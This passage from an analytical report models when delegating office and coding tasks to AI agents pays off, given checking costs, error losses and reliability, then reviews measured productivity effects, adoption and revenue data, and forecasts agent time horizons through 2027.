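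Under the formula, a 95% requirement is justified for the coding task only if an undetected failure would cost at least about $410,000. For the invoice, the threshold is $174. So 95% is a reasonable minimum for payments and for software whose faults could affect thousands of customers, but it is far too strict for code that an engineer will read before anyone uses it.

Changing one cost at a time shows which ones matter most:

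| Change | Coding task | Invoice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 98.2% |
| The agent is free | 27% | 98.0% |
| Checking costs twice as much | 55% | 98.6% |
| Repairs cost half as much | any rate | 98.2% |
| The check misses half as many failures | 35% | 96.5% |
| An undetected failure costs ten times as much | 73% | 99.8% |
| An undetected failure costs a tenth as much | 29% | 83.9% |

Checking and repair costs matter most for the coding task, because the check catches nearly all the failures. For the invoice, the loss from undetected failures outweighs all other costs, so cheaper AI makes almost no difference. But if software could compare each invoice with the purchase order for five cents and catch 95% of failures, the break-even rate would fall from 98% to 82%.

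"Any rate" means that delegation would pay even if every attempt needed repair, because fixing the agent's draft would be so much cheaper than starting again. That may be realistic for some code. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which found no agent patch ready to merge, estimated that fixing one would take 42 minutes on average, just over half of the 1.3 hours the original programmers had needed for the whole task. The estimates are rough. They are also probably too low, because METR's staff had the finished human version to compare with.

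### What checking costs

GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals, provides one of the few measurements of how long people spend checking work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review a result. If checking the coding task also took 27% as long as doing it, the check would cost $432 and the break-even rate would rise from 38% to 45%. The experts were grading the work for the study, so an ordinary review might be quicker.

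Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, calculated what happens if the expert reviews the model's work and redoes the whole task whenever it is unsatisfactory. That is the break-even formula with a perfect check and *R* equal to *H*, so *p** is simply (*A* + *V*)/*H*. In minutes, this comes to about 28%, and the results fit:

| Model | Share of results better than the expert's | Speed with one attempt | Speed with repeated attempts |
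|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 produced its drafts 90 times as fast as the experts, but the whole process was only 12% to 39% faster. Lijo points out that even an instant and perfect model could make the process at most 3.7 times as fast if somebody still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result.

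These figures understate the gain from delegating in one way, because experts rated many of GPT-5's losing results as acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They overstate it in another, because Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all its results. With one attempt, GPT-5 saved about $60 on an average task worth $400. If reviewers missed one catastrophic result in ten, an average loss of about $33,000 per missed result would cancel the saving.

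There are more studies of reviewing agents' code, but most measure how long a change waits, not how long somebody works on it. Their results also conflict. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) also found slightly more discussion of agents' changes and a longer median time before projects accepted them. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' changes faster than people's in every month studied.

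Agents' changes may have been accepted faster partly because many were not reviewed. Among projects that sometimes skip review, the share of agents' changes accepted without one was 69% for tests, 41% for restructuring and 25% for repairs, compared with between 8% and 14% for people's changes. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the agent-written changes that were reviewed had comments only from agents.

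Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a much larger effect from the software company Faros AI, which found that the median review took 441.5% longer in teams that used AI heavily than in teams that used it little. This figure comes from a vendor and covers everything the teams wrote, so it can't be used as a measure of the time it takes to check an agent's work. The same data show a 31.3% rise in changes accepted without review, which Osmani attributes to reviewers who couldn't keep up.

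The agent can reduce the time people spend checking its work by making that work easier to review. The 239 programmers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed didn't reject AI-written changes on principle, but they were more willing to spend time on a change that was limited in scope, came with an explanation and evidence of testing, and had a person who would answer questions about it.

### How much checking is worthwhile

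A check costs *V*, and each failure it catches costs *R* instead of *L*, so checking is worthwhile when *V* is less than (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *R*). At the costs in the examples, the company should keep checking coding tasks until the agent succeeds at about 91% of them, and invoices until it gets 99.6% right.

Before the company stops checking the agent's work, it needs good evidence that the agent has reached that level. According to the rule of thumb Lijo gives, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *q* after checking about 3/*q* results in a row without finding a failure. The exact numbers are 31 coding tasks and 739 invoices. The coding tasks would take a programmer 62 working days and the invoices would take a clerk about 15, so evidence builds up faster for short office tasks even though the standard for them is stricter.

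A checker can also choose how long to look. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding a mistake in *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Suppose κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and an undetected mistake wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 0.85% of results are wrong. The best checking time is about 12 minutes when 10% are wrong and less than a minute when 1% are wrong. In both cases, 0.85% of results still contain a mistake after checking. A better agent therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the checker spends less time looking. The exact result depends on the assumed curve, but it is a good reason for a company not to expect fewer errors just because it has bought a better agent.

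Checkers who trust an agent too much miss more of its errors. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short financial briefs written by another model, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When told that the rate was 3%, it looked up far fewer figures, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a mistake. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. The experiment tested only one reviewing model, on 40 briefs, but companies that use one agent to check another should probably avoid telling the checker how reliable the first agent is.

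An agent's check of its own work is not a good substitute either. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks, and nearly all of them checked their work almost every time. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong results passed, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they correctly found. A company can therefore take an agent's warning seriously, but has much less reason to trust a result just because the agent reported no error.

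The person who decides whether to check may not be the one who pays for the mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a worker in this position can rationally delegate too much and check too little, and that a small change in ability can suddenly move the worker from careful checking to none. If the clerk in the invoice example bears only $50 of the $500 loss, the clerk gains from checking only when the agent gets more than 4.5% of invoices wrong, while the company gains at any error rate above 0.4%. With an agent that gets 3% wrong, the clerk would stop checking and the company would lose money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the pressure to check too little will grow, because the cost of running agents is falling while the cost of expert checking is not.

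### Retries and longer tasks

If a repair means redoing the whole task, retries leave the break-even success rate unchanged, because another attempt is worthwhile only if the first one was. Retries increase the saving when the agent's success rate is above break-even and increase the loss when it is below. This is why repeated attempts helped GPT-5 in the GDPval calculation but made GPT-4o even slower.

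The benefit also depends on whether attempts fail independently. For a coding agent with a 50% success rate, the average costs are:

| Approach | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| A programmer does the task | $1,600 |
| One attempt by the agent | $1,385 |
| One retry, if attempts are independent | $1,283 |
| One retry, if the agent always fails the same tasks | $1,703 |

The agents METR tested usually got the same result each time they repeated a task, so the last row is often more accurate. Retrying makes most sense when an automatic test can check the work with almost no effort, or when the agent gets new information before it tries again.

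Delegating eventually becomes unprofitable as tasks get longer, because the agent succeeds less often. Suppose every cost in the coding example grows in proportion to the length of the task, so that the break-even success rate stays at 38%. The hypothetical agent with a 12-hour time horizon would then break even on tasks of about 25 hours if its success rate follows METR's curve, 22 hours if it follows the Weibull curve, and 17 hours if its failure rate is constant. Doubling the time horizon would double all three task lengths. Cheaper computing lowers the break-even rate, but if checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, the agent has to succeed at least 20% of the time even if it costs nothing to run.

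Splitting the work can help more. On METR's curve, delegating a 48-hour task in one piece would cost about $5,300, compared with $4,800 for a programmer to do it. Delegating it as six eight-hour pieces would cost about $3,800. This works only if somebody can check each piece separately and the pieces fit together. Fitting them together is often the hardest part of a large software project.

### People make mistakes too

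The formula so far assumes that the person never makes an undetected mistake. If people make such mistakes at a rate of *h*, human work costs *H* + *hL* on average. For the invoice, an error rate of 1% adds $5 to the $6 labour cost and lowers the agent's break-even success rate from about 98% to 96%. The agent can be less accurate than the clerk and still break even because it is cheaper.

Measured error rates suggest that 1% per invoice may be too low. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* combined 84 studies of how medical data get into databases. People who typed in each value once got 0.29% of the fields wrong. When two people entered the same data and somebody resolved the differences, the rate was 0.14%. The rate was 6.57% when people had to find the information in medical records themselves, a task closer to office work that requires interpretation.

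These rates are per field, not per document. If an invoice has ten fields and errors are independent, 0.29% per field means 2.9% of invoices contain a mistake. If each of those mistakes cost $500, the agent would break even at about 93%. Most would cost far less, since a misspelt street name matters less than a wrong bank account.

The difference can be much larger for long forms. In a survey of care workers described in *Validation and psychometric properties of the commitment to hip protectors (C-HiP) index*, volunteers had an error rate of 1.02%, but 83.7% of the questionnaires had at least one discrepancy between the first and second entry. Errors can also cluster in some of the records. At one site in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, 44% of the records contained errors, with an average of 35 errors in each of those records. A company that compares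 an agent's error rate per invoice with a clerk's error rate per field will badly misjudge how reliable each one is.

For code, there is no equally good measure of human error. In METR's maintainer study, reviewers approved 68% of human patches, all of which the projects had already accepted, so the rate mainly reflects disagreement among reviewers. But a company that requires 95% approval for its agents should first find out whether its own programmers would reach that rate with the same reviewers.

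A company that knows how much time AI saves and how many extra mistakes it causes can work out how long a mistake would have to take to fix to cancel the saving. Lijo does this for an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a problem chosen to be hard for it. Those with the model and some training finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but 40% of them got the answer wrong, compared with 15.5% of those without AI. Using the model therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the calculation works for any model.

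### From a task to a whole job

An agent may need to be much more reliable to do a whole job than to do any one of its tasks. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, holds that a product's value depends on the quality of every step multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows only most of the steps in a recipe. If an agent carries out five steps that must all be right, with no checks in between, each step has to be right 99.6% of the time for the result to be right 98% of the time.

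But the same theory can favour using an agent that is worse than a person. Suppose a worker does five steps, each at 95% of perfect quality. The product is worth 0.95⁵, or 77%, of its maximum. An agent then takes over one step at only 90% quality, and the worker uses the extra time to raise the other four to 97%. The product is now worth 80%. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) calls this the "focus" mechanism and shows that it can raise workers' incomes, because the steps people still do become more valuable. The benefit depends on whether extra time improves the worker's remaining steps, which it won't if the worker already does them as well as possible.

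Whether delegating pays also depends on the order of the steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that can let AI do several consecutive steps and check only the last result. In one example, each step takes a person 8 minutes, or 6 minutes to prompt the AI and check its work, with a 70% chance of success. (The minutes are illustrative, since the model has no fixed unit of time.) For a single step, repeating the attempt until it succeeds takes 8.6 minutes on average, so the person should do it. For two such steps in a row with one check at the end, using AI takes 12.2 minutes on average, compared with 16 for the person. If a step that AI does badly comes between them, the firm uses no AI.

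An agent can therefore be worth using for a complete sequence even when it isn't worth using for any single step. For the same reason, a small improvement in reliability can suddenly make a long sequence profitable after years in which better models made little difference. Demirer and colleagues assume that the final check catches every failure and takes no longer for a long sequence than for a short one. Neither assumption is likely to hold for complex software, where a reviewer may have to read everything the agent did. Both fit invoices better, because a reviewer can compare the supplier, the order and the amount at the end.

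Partial automation raises output if it frees time at a bottleneck, the step that limits how much work gets done. Suppose a clerk spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on invoices, and an agent reduces this to five hours of checking and repair. The clerk's work now takes 25 hours, so the same person can handle 60% more of it. Even if the invoices took no time, output could only double, because the other 20 hours of work would remain. If every payment must also wait for a manager who has no spare time, output won't rise until somebody changes the approval process.

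Agents are often limited by missing information. In Epoch AI's email example, models in 2025 could write a good message but didn't know whether the recipient wanted the job on offer, or what two colleagues had agreed in conversation. Greater accuracy wouldn't help with those messages, but access to the right calendar and notes would let an agent answer some of them.

### Finding the threshold for a particular kind of work

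Even within one office, relying on the average success rate can lead to the wrong decision about delegating. Suppose 80% of a company's invoices are standard, and the agent gets 99.5% of those right but only 90% of the unusual ones. Its overall rate is 97.6%, just below break-even. Per 1,000 invoices, the company loses about $1,600 if it delegates all of them but saves about $2,600 if it delegates only the standard ones. To do that, it needs a cheap and reliable way to recognise unusual invoices, such as a rule that sends any invoice with a new supplier or a missing order number to a person.

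A company could measure most of the quantities in the formula in a trial where clerks and agents process the same few hundred invoices. It would record the minutes each person spent on entry, checking and repair, and have somebody check every result without knowing whether a clerk or an agent produced it. To measure how many failures the normal check catches, it could put known mistakes into some of the invoices, although planted mistakes may be easier to find than real ones. For software, the trial would have to follow the code for some months after delivery, because many faults appear only when customers use it or another programmer changes it.

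The loss from an undetected failure is the hardest quantity to measure, because rare disasters can account for much of it. If one undetected invoice error in 1,000 costs $250,000 and the others cost $250 each, the average is about $500, but a trial with a few hundred invoices would almost certainly produce an estimate of $250. Limiting the loss is usually easier than estimating it. If spending limits and delayed payments kept the average loss to $50, the agent in the example would break even at 84% reliability.

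## What economic effects have been measured so far?

The evidence is strongest on how much people use agents, and gets progressively weaker on how much faster individuals work, how much more companies produce, and what happens to jobs and national productivity. Use and revenue have multiplied within a year. Trials show that individuals now work faster with AI on suitable tasks, but do not establish the size of the speedup on ordinary work. METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as it used to, but most of the key evidence is secret. Large studies of jobs and firms have found small effects, or effects limited to young workers, and their data mostly predate agents that can work for days.

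### Use and revenue

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday, roughly the equivalent of one agent running around the clock for each researcher working that day. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the researchers' working time.

Running time is a poor measure of how much agents achieve, and some of these agents were helpers started by other agents, so the figure doesn't mean that each researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues.

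OpenAI is also an extreme case, because its staff have easy access to agents and don't pay for them. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, up from about 40% in August 2025, The Next Web reports. At other organisations, about 17% of the active users of ChatGPT and Codex used Codex by June 2026, up from almost none the previous August, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Yet Codex produced 63% of those organisations' output tokens, so a small group of users accounts for most of the output.

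All these figures come from OpenAI, which, as The Next Web points out, has a financial interest in the product it is measuring. One figure from outside the company, which METR cited in February, is that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the changes saved on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

Coding is still the most common use, but office work is catching up. The number of non-developers using Codex at organisations other than OpenAI grew 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, from a very low base. Within OpenAI, the median user in customer support produced 32 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, compared with 27 times in engineering. OpenAI found that its data scientists and researchers used Codex most for coding, while its finance, marketing and operations staff used it most for "knowledge work". More than a quarter of the work that business staff gave Codex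 was coding, such as automating a task or converting data.

"Knowledge work" is too broad a category to show how much of this was routine administration. About 26% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours, but a language model estimated those times, so they are uncertain. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the tasks succeeded.

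Revenue is a better sign of value than tokens, because customers have to pay. Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, a rate that would still multiply revenue 4.7 times in a year. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026.

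Todd argues that AI is probably worth more to customers than they pay for it, because competition from open models keeps prices low. That is likely true of customers who keep buying after comparing the costs with the results. Others may be paying for experiments they will later abandon. The revenue also includes sales of chatbots as well as agents.

### How much faster do people work?

METR ran the best-known trials of AI's effect on programmers. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. This result is out of date because the tools were much weaker than today's agents.

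A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

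Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because developers withheld from the trial the tasks on which AI would help most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Other developers refused to take part, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

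A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 4% of the time on 80 of them and 90% on the other 20. If the developer submits only the first 80, the trial would measure a saving of 4%, but the saving across all 100 tasks is about 21%.

METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made the problem worse. Timing was also unreliable when developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes a little more firmly that recent models cause "material acceleration", though the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

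By November, METR had tried a design that avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

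No participant could hold back tasks or had to work without AI. But the trial measures only the advantage of one model over another. Multiplying 1.8 by the gain from the earlier trial would not give a valid total, because the tasks and participants were different.

The task also suits agents well because a computer can time the script after every change, so an agent can try many ideas and keep those that work. Working 1.8 times as fast may produce less than 1.8 times as much in eight hours, since if the easy improvements come first, the last few hours may add little for either group. This was a small test of a method on one task, so it is good evidence that newer models speed up this kind of work but weak evidence about programming in general.

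Time savings can overstate the value that agents add. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately, defining value by what workers, their teams or their managers would find valuable. A programmer who uses an agent to build ten internal tools in a day saves a lot of time compared with writing them by hand. But if nobody would otherwise have paid for the tools, the company gains much less than that time would normally be worth.

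### From more code to more output

According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI reports that each active contributor now ships several times as much code as before 2025. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Researchers also asked colleagues for less help with faults, and one team closed its staffed support sessions. OpenAI warns that more code may not mean more research progress, and that a shortage of computing power may increasingly limit the number of experiments.

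Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa at METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of an individual Anthropic researcher.

The model in METR (2026) treats research as a mixture of coding and other work. If β is the share of time a researcher spent on coding before AI, *g* is how many times faster an hour of coding has become, and σ is how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work, the researcher's total output grows by a factor of

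*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this simplifies to *g*^β and the researcher divides time as before, so eight times as much code means coding is eight times as fast. For other values of σ, the speed must be calculated from the amount of code. The table gives results for σ from 0.5 to 2, first assuming that the extra code is as useful as the old code, then assuming that only half of all the code is.

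| Time spent coding before AI | All code useful | Half the code useful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 1.5 times | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| 33% | 1.9 to 2.0 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 50% | 2.7 to 2.9 times | 1.9 to 2.1 times |

Kwa's conclusion therefore holds only if researchers spent at least about a third of their time coding and most of the new code is worth having. Both are plausible at an AI company, but producing eight times as much code doesn't make a researcher eight times as productive.

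### Is Anthropic making progress twice as fast?

METR has also tried to measure the output of a whole company. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

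The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam used in the comparison with real work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

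METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgment very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public case also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the pace. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free tokens for the work, and it was free to disclose that there were redactions, which are good reasons to trust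 its honesty but don't make the estimate more precise.

If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. (Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.) The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If methods provided half of the earlier progress and growth in computing power hasn't changed, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. If they provided two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
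2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

Staff at Anthropic informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Their agreement with the calculation is weak evidence, since METR has found that people judge their own speed-up badly. The calculation is also extremely sensitive to the figure used for overall progress. If methods provided half of the earlier progress, the first two steps give a labour increase of 2.6 times when overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, about 8 times when it is 1.9 times as fast, and 25 times when it is three times as fast. The lowest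 result is close to Kwa's estimate from the amount of code, so the two approaches don't necessarily conflict.

Anthropic is also a poor guide to what an ordinary company would gain. It has stronger models than the ones it sells, doesn't pay retail prices to use them, and makes a product that programmers build and computers can test. A logistics company that gave its clerks the same agents would still have to wait for drivers, customers and customs offices.

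### Jobs and national productivity

Three large studies cover employment and firms, but they mostly measure the effect of chatbots and early coding tools. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from a large US payroll company and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, but rising interest rates and the end of a hiring boom in technology may still have hurt junior programmers more than other young workers.

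*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect on either, and its confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time.

The two results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring juniors without changing anyone's current pay or hours. Denmark and the United States also have different labour markets. Neither study can show what happened after companies gained access to agents that complete tasks that take several hours.

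Firms reported little change from AI by early 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the following three years. Executives may miss small gains, but they would probably notice a doubling of output.

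National productivity is a country's output divided by the hours its people work, so a large gain in one occupation can be almost invisible in it. The next table uses invented but plausible figures:

| | Programmers | Clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all paid work | 2% | 12% |
| Share who delegate regularly | 50% | 10% |
| Time saved by those who do, after checking | 30% | 15% |
| Saving in national working time | 0.30% | 0.18% |

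The total productivity gain is about half a percent. Spread over two years, it would add around a quarter of a percentage point to annual productivity growth, which often changes by a full point from year to year for unrelated reasons. If clerks delegated as often as programmers and saved as much time, they alone would contribute 1.8%. The national effect therefore depends more on ordinary office work than on programming, even though most of the measured gains are in programming.

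### Why use can soar before national figures move

AI revenue has grown fast but from a small base, which partly explains why its measured economic effect is still small. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, or about 0.2% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy. Even if all its customers were American and got three dollars' worth of work for each dollar they paid, their net gain would be less than half a percent of US output. Another year of tenfold growth would make the effect large enough to see clearly.

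Low reliability also limits the gains more in some kinds of work than in others. Researchers at OpenAI use agents heavily, although the agents fail more than half of the longer tasks without supervision. METR's developers turned down paid work rather than do without AI. Unreliable agents can therefore still be very useful to people who check the results. Low reliability better explains the slow progress in office administration, where one undetected mistake can cancel the savings from dozens of successes.

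How much a company uses agents seems to depend on its habits and organisation as well as on the agents' reliability. At OpenAI, where cost and access were hardly an obstacle, the average engineer did most of their AI work through Codex by December 2025, but legal, finance and recruiting staff reached that point around April 2026. Improvements in the models probably explain some of the delay. An ordinary company also has to buy the software, connect it to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change its approval rules. Until it does, work finished faster at one step may only wait longer at the next.

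The gains may also be confined to a few firms. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that the 10% of firms that use AI most generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms. If all firms had the same number of users and the other 90% were typical, the top 10% would produce almost half of the tokens. An average across firms could look flat even if a minority changed a great deal. But these figures measure AI use, and heavy users may be wasteful, so testing this explanation would require data on the same firms' sales, costs and staff.

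Published measurements lag behind the agents available. METR's second trial began in August 2025, and better models were on sale by the time its results appeared in February 2026. Time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, so a study that takes a year to publish describes agents far weaker than the ones its readers can use.

National accounts can also miss gains in software. Statisticians generally value a program that a company writes for its own use at what it cost to write. If an agent halves that cost, recorded investment may fall even though the company has the same program. The saving appears in the figures only when the company uses the freed time to produce something else or employs fewer people. Such errors could hide a modest gain, but hardly a general doubling of output, which would show up in companies' sales and staffing however statisticians valued the software.

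## How far could agents get by the end of 2027?

If METR's recent trend continues, by the end of 2027 the best agents will have an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a person about 13 working weeks. If growth slows to its long-run rate, the figure is nearly four weeks. A similar calculation for the tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate gives about two working days. Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious, although the best-known scenario of very rapid progress predicted faster progress than occurred. Forecasts for office administration are rarer and include little about accuracy, which largely determines whether delegating saves money.

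### Extending the trend

The simplest method is to assume that the current horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. The end of 2027 is 13.3 months after METR's update of 20 November 2026, which is enough time for 3.7 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 13 (2^3.7). An assumed 50% horizon of 40 hours would grow to about 520 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for slower growth, assuming that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks stays at an eighth of the 50% horizon. The last row extrapolates the March-to-October growth in the two horizons implied by OpenAI's success rates.

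| Tasks | Doubling time | 50% horizon, end of 2027 | 80% horizon, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks | 3.6 months | 520 hours (13 weeks) | 65 hours |
| METR's software tasks | 7 months | 150 hours (nearly 4 weeks) | 19 hours |
| Tasks delegated at OpenAI | 5 months at 50%, 19 months at 80% | 16 hours (2 days) | 28 minutes |

The starting point adds more uncertainty than the measured doubling time. ErnestScribbler estimated that METR's human times could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error that large would put the first result between 6 and 30 weeks, while changing the doubling time by 10% would put it between 10 and 17 weeks.

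The OpenAI row is much weaker evidence because it uses only two months of data. Extrapolating the success rates instead of the horizons gives a far more optimistic forecast. If the log odds of success keep rising at the same pace, agents will complete about 88% of both the two-to-four-hour and the four-to-eight-hour tasks by the end of 2027, whereas the horizons in the table imply about 66% and 60%.

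On METR's curve, an agent with a 520-hour horizon would complete about 85% of week-long tasks, far above the 38% break-even rate in the earlier coding example. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about half an hour or less.

Cotra suggests that task length may stop mattering at some point. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one test, but they can split up a month-long project, and teams nearly always split up projects that take years of work. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the others and split projects of almost any size among them. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. At the faster growth rate, the 50% horizon would pass 80 hours in March 2027, but the 80% horizon, which is closer to "consistently", would do so only in early 2028.

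### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The old trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case growth had sped up. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once, and in March Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. The horizon of a working week reported in November is well above the January forecast and well below the March one.

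*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

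Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts in one survey were mostly good but far too low on a cybersecurity test.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
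| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey median) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, short computer tasks, end of 2025 (survey median) | 60% | 72.6% |

Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. The fast trend continued, which is a moderate reason to give the 3.6-month doubling more weight than the seven-month one. The reason is only moderate because forecasts that extend the latest trend fail when the trend changes.

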